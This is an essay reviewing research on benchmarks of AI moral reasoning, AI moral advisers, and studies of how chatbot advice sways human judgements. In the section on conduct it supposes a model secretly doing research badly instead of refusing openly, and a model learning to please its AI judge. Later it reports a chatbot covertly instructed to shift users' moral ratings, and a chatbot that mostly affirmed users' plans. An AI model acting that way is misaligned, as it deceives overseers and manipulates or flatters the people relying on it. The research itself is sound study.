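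Zhu and Lazar found that, on 100 cases, lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72 per cent. They found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's requirement that lists be general. Rewriting those lists raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

This is good evidence that the earlier scores were too low, but it is less clear that writing lists measures moral reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 per cent. In ordinary answers, Llama scored 54 per cent and Gemini 72. Perhaps the small model knows nearly as much about ethics but is worse at using it, which is roughly how Zhu and Lazar read the result. But a long list of standard considerations, such as consent, harm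 and fairness, will cover much of any philosopher's list, and the coverage score does not penalise irrelevant items. In the hospital case, the hard part would be noticing the sedative and seeing that it undermines the patient's refusal.

### Changing with the context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked whether models change their verdicts when people do. They began with dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader when that is the only way to save the gang's hostages. They then altered the descriptions by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family.

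The study tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas, which were changed to involve family, make the suffering vivid or make the benefit explicit, though not every dilemma suited all three changes. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size. People moved most when family was involved (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5) and least when the benefit was explicit (8.3). On average, the models showed the opposite order.

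A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers where people changed theirs. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the survey on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35 per cent. Yet OpenHermes's shifts correlated more closely with people's when the benefit was explicit (0.52, against 0.40 for GPT-4o Mini) and when the suffering was vivid (0.61, against 0.50). These comparisons are rough, because with only 20 dilemmas a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

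It is also uncertain which shifts a good judge should make. Someone who believes that people owe more to their families will count the third change as morally relevant, while a strict utilitarian will count it as a source of bias. A doctor allocating kidneys should ignore that one patient is her cousin, even if most people in her position would not. A vivid description of screams adds no new fact if the reader already knew that the hostages were terrified. The study therefore measures how closely a model's shifts resemble those of humans, and Sauter and Schirmer agree that how sensitive a model should be is an open question.

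All three changes also push towards breaking the rule, and the study didn't test irrelevant changes as a control. A model that was merely suggestible might have produced similar results. A better test would include facts that should make breaking the rule harder to justify, such as a chance that the gang's leader is about to surrender, and facts that should make no difference.

### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

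A benchmark is a standard set of test cases and a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. They give several arguments, which don't all depend on one another.

Critics start with the dilemmas that many researchers use as test cases. Philosophers designed the trolley problem to bring out conflicts between theories and between people's intuitions. It deliberately has no right answer, so marking a model right or wrong on it makes no sense.

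Researchers often fill the gap with survey data. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. LaCroix and Luccioni object, much as Rivelli does, that what people say they want doesn't settle what a car ought to do. The survey is at most a proxy for the right answer. They worry that a carmaker could still advertise a high score as proof that its car is more ethical than a competitor's.

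LaCroix and Luccioni's deepest objection is that a benchmark needs a ground truth, and a ground truth about ethics requires moral facts. Moral realists believe in such facts. Error theorists think all moral claims are false, and emotivists think moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni take no side, but they complain that researchers who publish an ethics score have assumed realism without defending it.

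Finally, they argue that even if moral facts existed, a benchmark would be impossible, because no set of cases can cover the "long tail" of rare situations. Unfamiliar cases are more dangerous in a hospital than in chess, because a mistake can kill a patient rather than just lose a game.

The objection to dilemmas is correct, but it doesn't apply to easy cases. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, points out that many prospective users care less about hard dilemmas than about basic moral competence. They want to know whether a household robot will stop what it is doing to keep a child from falling down the stairs, or whether a healthcare system will put patients ahead of its designer's deals with drug companies. The paper accepts that many moral questions have no uniquely correct answer, but still calls for shared benchmarks that state exactly which ability each test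 measures and how people will use the results.

The long tail limits what a good score can show, but testing is still useful. Suppose a model makes no serious mistakes in 300 cases that a hospital picks at random from its files. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 1 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but a rate just below that would still mean almost 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 cases. It can be much less confident about cases unlike those in its files. Engineers who test brakes have the same difficulty, and their tests are still useful.

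The argument about moral facts is stronger against a benchmark that claims to measure how ethical a system is than against one that claims something narrower. For example, a researcher can test consistency by asking the same question in two formats and comparing the answers, which requires no moral facts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes measuring competence by structural conditions before anyone decides which values a model should have. Transitivity is an obvious candidate for a minimum condition.

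Tests of relevance and reasonableness need moral assumptions. A researcher who marks a model down for favouring attractive patients assumes that looks shouldn't matter. But realists, emotivists and error theorists could all agree to hold a hospital's program to that standard, just as medical schools examine students in ethics without settling whether moral facts exist.

LaCroix and Luccioni could reply that such an exam measures agreement with the values of the medical profession. They would be right, which fits their own proposal that researchers ask whose values a system follows instead of how ethical it is. A hospital could accept that advice and still use benchmarks, as long as it published the values behind them and didn't call the result an ethics score.

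Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, see a different fault in existing tests. Most tests address what the paper calls the moral value problem, which is to estimate how likely a given population is to reach each possible judgement on a question. Far fewer address the moral norm problem, in which the model gets a question and a moral theory and must derive a judgement from the theory's principles with a valid justification. A model could do well on either problem and badly on the other. For example, it could predict accurately that most Americans would want the doctor to try again but be unable to work out what Kant's theory implies.

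Kierans and colleagues therefore want experts to write a ground truth for each theory. This avoids part of LaCroix and Luccioni's objection, because Kant's theory can have implications whether or not it is true. Some disagreement remains, since Kantians dispute how to apply Kant's test and utilitarians can expect different results from a second conversation with the antibiotic patient. Such a test can show that a model judges options on their merits only if the theory is right. It would be most useful to a hospital that has already chosen its principles and wants to know whether a program can apply them.

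They also recommend scoring the reasoning and the verdict separately. A model can reach an acceptable verdict by bad reasoning, or apply a principle correctly and reach a verdict that most people reject. They add that a model can mention a consideration without using it, which is another reason not to read too much into the lists Zhu and Lazar collected.

### From verdicts to conduct

Many people break promises they know they should keep. Snoswell and colleagues hold that in language models, too, understanding moral concepts does not predict acting on them. They see this gap as an opportunity, because developers could use a model's good moral judgement to train its behaviour, for instance by having one copy score what another copy does. But the trained copy might learn to please its judge, as models do with human raters.

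A model's conduct could also depart from its stated views without anyone noticing. Suppose a model has ethical doubts about research a company asks it to do. It could refuse openly, or it could do the work badly and say nothing. The doubts might be reasonable either way, but the company would learn about them only if the model refused openly.

A questionnaire about research ethics would probably not reveal how a model would act. To test conduct, researchers must give a model something to do, and only 2 of the 69 surveyed papers used interactive situations. One had models play text adventure games in which the researchers had labelled actions as morally good or bad. It was the only paper in which the models had to find the relevant facts for themselves.

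A hospital could run a similar test with its own records. Staff could ask an evaluator whether a patient's wealth should affect who gets a kidney, then have it rank past patients from their complete files, with no effect on anyone's treatment. If the evaluator answered no but ranked wealthy patients higher, the staff would have to check whether those patients were also healthier, for example by changing only the address and occupation in each file and repeating the ranking. They would need to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model, because each result would apply only to the version tested.

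## Whether the machine should decide or only advise

Even an evaluator that passed every test could be used in different ways. A hospital could carry out its verdicts automatically, show them to a doctor as advice, or have the program question the doctor without giving a verdict. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) calls these approaches exhaustive, auxiliary and Socratic, and defends the Socratic one. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) instead defends a program that gives verdicts but leaves the decision to its user.

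### An adviser that applies your own values

Giubilini and Savulescu start from small failures that people could avoid with more time and information, without needing better values. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. Someone who cares about hens chooses eggs by the picture on the box.

The user of their artificial moral adviser would enter her principles, and the program would gather the relevant facts and return the option that fits those principles best, or a ranking. If she has no explicit theory, it can ask how she would judge various cases and work out rules from her answers, much as the Andersons' programs do with ethicists. She could also choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts.

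The design borrows from Firth's ideal observer, but its verdicts are conditional on the user's own principles, so nobody has to pick one moral theory for everyone. But the adviser would also serve a cruel person's principles just as efficiently. Giubilini and Savulescu would have experts build in limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. They admit that killing or stealing is occasionally right, and accept that the adviser would be unreliable in those cases.

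Users may also find it hard to say what their values are. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people's values often change and that people do not always recognise the ones they hold.

### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers think this adviser leaves its user too passive. She doesn't need to understand how its advice follows from her values, so if the adviser stopped working, her decisions might be no better than before she used it. It also gives her little reason to question those values.

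The user of their Socratic assistant proposes an answer first, and the program tests it. It checks her factual claims, asks what she means by vague words, points out invalid arguments and tells her when her view departs from common opinion. With suitable sensors, it could warn her that she is too tired or hungry to decide well. She makes the final decision. Lara's later version, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), adds help with imagining how the other people involved think and feel.

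Suppose a woman is booking dinner for her father's birthday. She likes the look of a restaurant called the Green Barn, mostly because of its name and its green sign. She has told the artificial moral adviser how much she cares about three things. Giubilini and Savulescu give no formula, so these numbers are only an illustration:

| Restaurant | Animal welfare (weight 0.6) | Staff pay (0.2) | Father's enjoyment (0.2) | Total |
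|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Barn | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Vegetarian café | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Grill with free-range meat | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |

The adviser finds that the Green Barn buys its meat from intensive farms, and recommends the café. This takes her a few seconds and corrects what was a mistake by her own standards.

The Socratic assistant begins by asking what she plans to do and why. She answers that the Green Barn is kind to animals, and it asks for her evidence and tells her about the farms. When she switches to the café, it asks why her father's enjoyment should count for so little on his own birthday. She may have a good reply. But if she decides that his enjoyment matters as much as animal welfare, and would now give each a weight of 0.4, the grill scores 7.4 and the café 6.0. The assistant leaves her to reach that conclusion herself.

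The designs are more alike than this suggests. Giubilini and Savulescu want their adviser to remind users of a companion's preferences, and they expect surprising advice to make people think. A utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give away half her income might give away a third instead, or decide that she is not a utilitarian.

The Socratic assistant is also less neutral than Lara hopes. He would build in standards of good reasoning but no particular moral values. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that checking whether a judgement is plausible already comes close to introducing moral content. A program that told an early opponent of slavery that few people shared her view would have been accurate but might have discouraged her. An assistant could also steer the daughter through its choice of questions, without recommending anything, if it asked about the father's enjoyment and never mentioned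 the animals.

The Socratic assistant also requires a lot of effort from its users. Lara concedes that it will appeal mainly to people who already want to examine their lives, and even they may not want to defend their choice of eggs in a supermarket.

### When a machine might decide

Some decisions leave no time for a machine to advise a person. When a self-driving car is about to hit a pedestrian, there is no time to ask the passenger what counts as harm. Other decisions are too numerous for people to make one by one. If an online forum receives a million posts a day and a moderator needs 30 seconds for each, checking them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. In such settings, people can still write the rule and review a sample of the results.

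The Andersons would let machines decide only where ethicists agree. This works well for a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, because the designers can leave out disputed cases or have the robot call a nurse. It works less well for a self-driving car, which cannot put off a disputed case. Agreement among ethicists also doesn't show that the people affected would agree.

Other defenders of moral machines go further. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins collect these defenders' arguments and reply to each in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about a moral situation without a person's input at the time.

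Some argue that machines that make moral decisions are inevitable because robots already work in hospitals and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in a serious setting without making moral decisions. For example, the program Corti analyzes a caller's breathing and speech during an emergency call to estimate the risk of a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do.

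Another argument is that robots need ethics so that they don't hurt people. Critics reply that lawn mowers have guards and lifts have door sensors, but nobody calls these devices moral. Some engineers say robots are becoming too complex for anyone to foresee what they will do, so the robots must be able to judge new situations for themselves. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where people use such robots. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless because it only plays Go.

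They also doubt that machines should stop people from misusing them. A car that refuses to start for a drunk driver would trap a woman who has had a few drinks and is fleeing a violent partner. They argue that someone would already have to know the right answers to confirm the claim that machines would reason better than people. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

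These replies work well against exaggerated marketing, and Corti shows how much a machine can help without deciding. They are less convincing about cars. A guard on a lawn mower protects people with almost no downside for anyone, but braking hard for a pedestrian can endanger the driver behind. Someone still has to write a rule for that, whether the car is called "safe" or "moral". Keeping such cars off the road would avoid the problem, but if they crash less often than human drivers, it would also lead to more deaths.

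### Skill, responsibility and the right to object

If a hospital lets a program settle every refusal of treatment for ten years, its doctors may be badly out of practice when a case comes up that the program cannot handle. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss of skill moral deskilling. Lara and Deckers use her argument against handing decisions to machines, as do van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Both papers add Aristotle's view that practising moral judgement is part of a good life, so people would lose something even if the program never failed. The prediction about skill is plausible, but both papers support it with philosophical argument rather than measurements of how people's judgement changes.

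Lara and Deckers also fear, much as Talat and colleagues do, that obeying a machine would hold back moral progress by cutting debate short. Developers can update a machine, but only if people keep debating moral questions themselves.

Automatic verdicts also make it unclear who is responsible. If one wrongly denies a patient a kidney, the doctor can say she didn't decide, the hospital can say it followed the program, and the developer can say the hospital chose the weights. Most philosophers think a robot cannot be responsible in the way an adult human can, although *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges that view. Having a doctor approve each verdict helps only if she has the time and authority to disagree.

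The patient also has a claim to be heard. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest some decisions that organisations make about them by automated means alone. Correcting the facts may not be enough when the decision is a moral one, because a patient who accepts every number in her file may still think the hospital gives too little weight to waiting time. Someone must be able to hear that argument and change the rule. This is easier when the machine only advises, because the patient can take her objection to the doctor who made the decision.

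### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Advice has its own problem, which philosophers call moral deference. In 2009 the British philosopher Alison Hills described a woman, Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who says it is wrong, and she believes him.

Nobody would object if Eleanor had asked him when a train leaves, rather than whether eating meat is wrong. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases, such as eating oysters. When she turns down a steak, she is also not responding to whatever makes eating it wrong. Hills concludes that adults usually have strong reason to work out moral questions for themselves.

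The usual reply is that people rightly defer to wiser friends. Giubilini and Savulescu note that most of us sometimes ask what a person we admire would do. A man who knows he is prone to jealousy may do better to trust a calm friend about whether his wife has treated him badly. Working it out for himself might improve his understanding, but his mistakes would hurt his wife. Similarly, if a doctor ignores good advice because she wants to reach her own view of a dying patient's rights, her mistakes would hurt the patient.

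Both sides are partly right. Hills identifies something Eleanor lacks, but this doesn't show that Eleanor should have ignored her friend. She could stop eating meat now and think about the reasons later. It also matters whether someone takes a fact or a moral conclusion on trust. If a program tells her that a farm keeps its hens in cages, she relies on it for the fact and can draw the moral conclusion herself. Much of what the artificial moral adviser does is supply facts like this. Accepting a bare verdict from a chatbot is closer to what Eleanor did.

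The reply about friends assumes that people can tell who is wise. They usually know a friend's record and would notice if he gave opposite advice on Monday and Tuesday, but users of a chatbot may never see its other answers.

### Whether advice stays advice

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and told others that the same text came from a "moral advisor".

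Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the experiment with 1,269 people and removed the reasons from half of the answers. The table shows how many participants thought it right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley:

| Experiment and adviser | Advice to push | Advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
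| 2022, ChatGPT with reasons | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 2022, "moral advisor" with reasons | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2023, ChatGPT with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| 2023, ChatGPT without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| 2023, "moral advisor" with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| 2023, "moral advisor" without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Most participants did not notice the influence. In the earlier experiment, 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made depended on which advice they had read. Only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have judged the same way without it.

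These are very large effects, but neither experiment had a group that judged without advice, so the gap does not measure how far each answer moved people from their own view. The 2022 figures also cover only the 767 participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. The other 59 per cent presumably paid less attention, and the advice may have influenced them less. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice likewise influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, although it did not affect every decision.

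Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice, whether or not it comes with reasons, because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, adding explanations to a verdict would do little to protect a doctor's judgement. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice from AI.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, also found that reasons mattered. They had 165 people in Russia answer 18 dilemmas, some after hearing recordings presented as an AI. The supposed AI had clearly more influence when it gave reasons, by 0.80 standard deviations, and then had nearly as much as six actors who all gave the same answer. However, the paper's account of its measure is confusing, because it takes the expected answers from people who heard no advice but counts closeness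 to those answers as conformity to the AI.

Conversations differ from a single piece of advice because the user can argue back. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to push high ratings down and low ratings up. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people with low ratings to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings stayed about the same for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

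Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation. They also say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but their data do not establish this, because the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation. Their claim that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker still. They inferred it from participants finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

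The influence does not always last. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that a robot's advice influenced people's moral choices as much as a human's did, but that people often returned towards their first preference after hearing a different view.

Ordinary advice may have less effect than deliberate persuasion. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, let people decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody:

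| Adviser | Average donation | Advisers who affirmed the person's plan |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | 87% |
| Another participant | £28.30 | 47% |
| Nobody | £30.40 | |

The donations did not differ significantly, even though people rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations). The evidence that advice had no effect is only weak to moderate. One likely reason for the small differences is that the chatbot mostly went along with its users. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

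People noticed that the chatbot agreed with them more, but they didn't hold this against it. The more an adviser of either kind agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. This kind of advice leaves people's decisions alone but doesn't improve them, and a doctor who is about to make a mistake needs an adviser that will say so.

Some people treat a chatbot as an authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations, describes users who repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or drug use was acceptable and often adopted the answers as their own standards. These cases show that such reliance happens, but not how common it is.

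Most people still distinguish between advice and control. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built three AI advisers for each of 121 people, based on that person's values. When participants chose which adviser to ask about a dilemma, they most often (40 per cent of the time) picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. In new tasks, they refused all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38 per cent of the time when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, so people might hand over more decisions in practice, especially when they are busy.

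A hospital could easily borrow one feature of the Socratic assistant by having the doctor write down her own judgement before she sees the program's. The program could still change her mind. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed people arguments from ChatGPT against the judgement they had just made about the trolley problem, and 32 per cent reversed it. But a doctor who changed her mind would at least have a record of it, whereas most of the people in the 2022 experiment believed the advice had made no difference.
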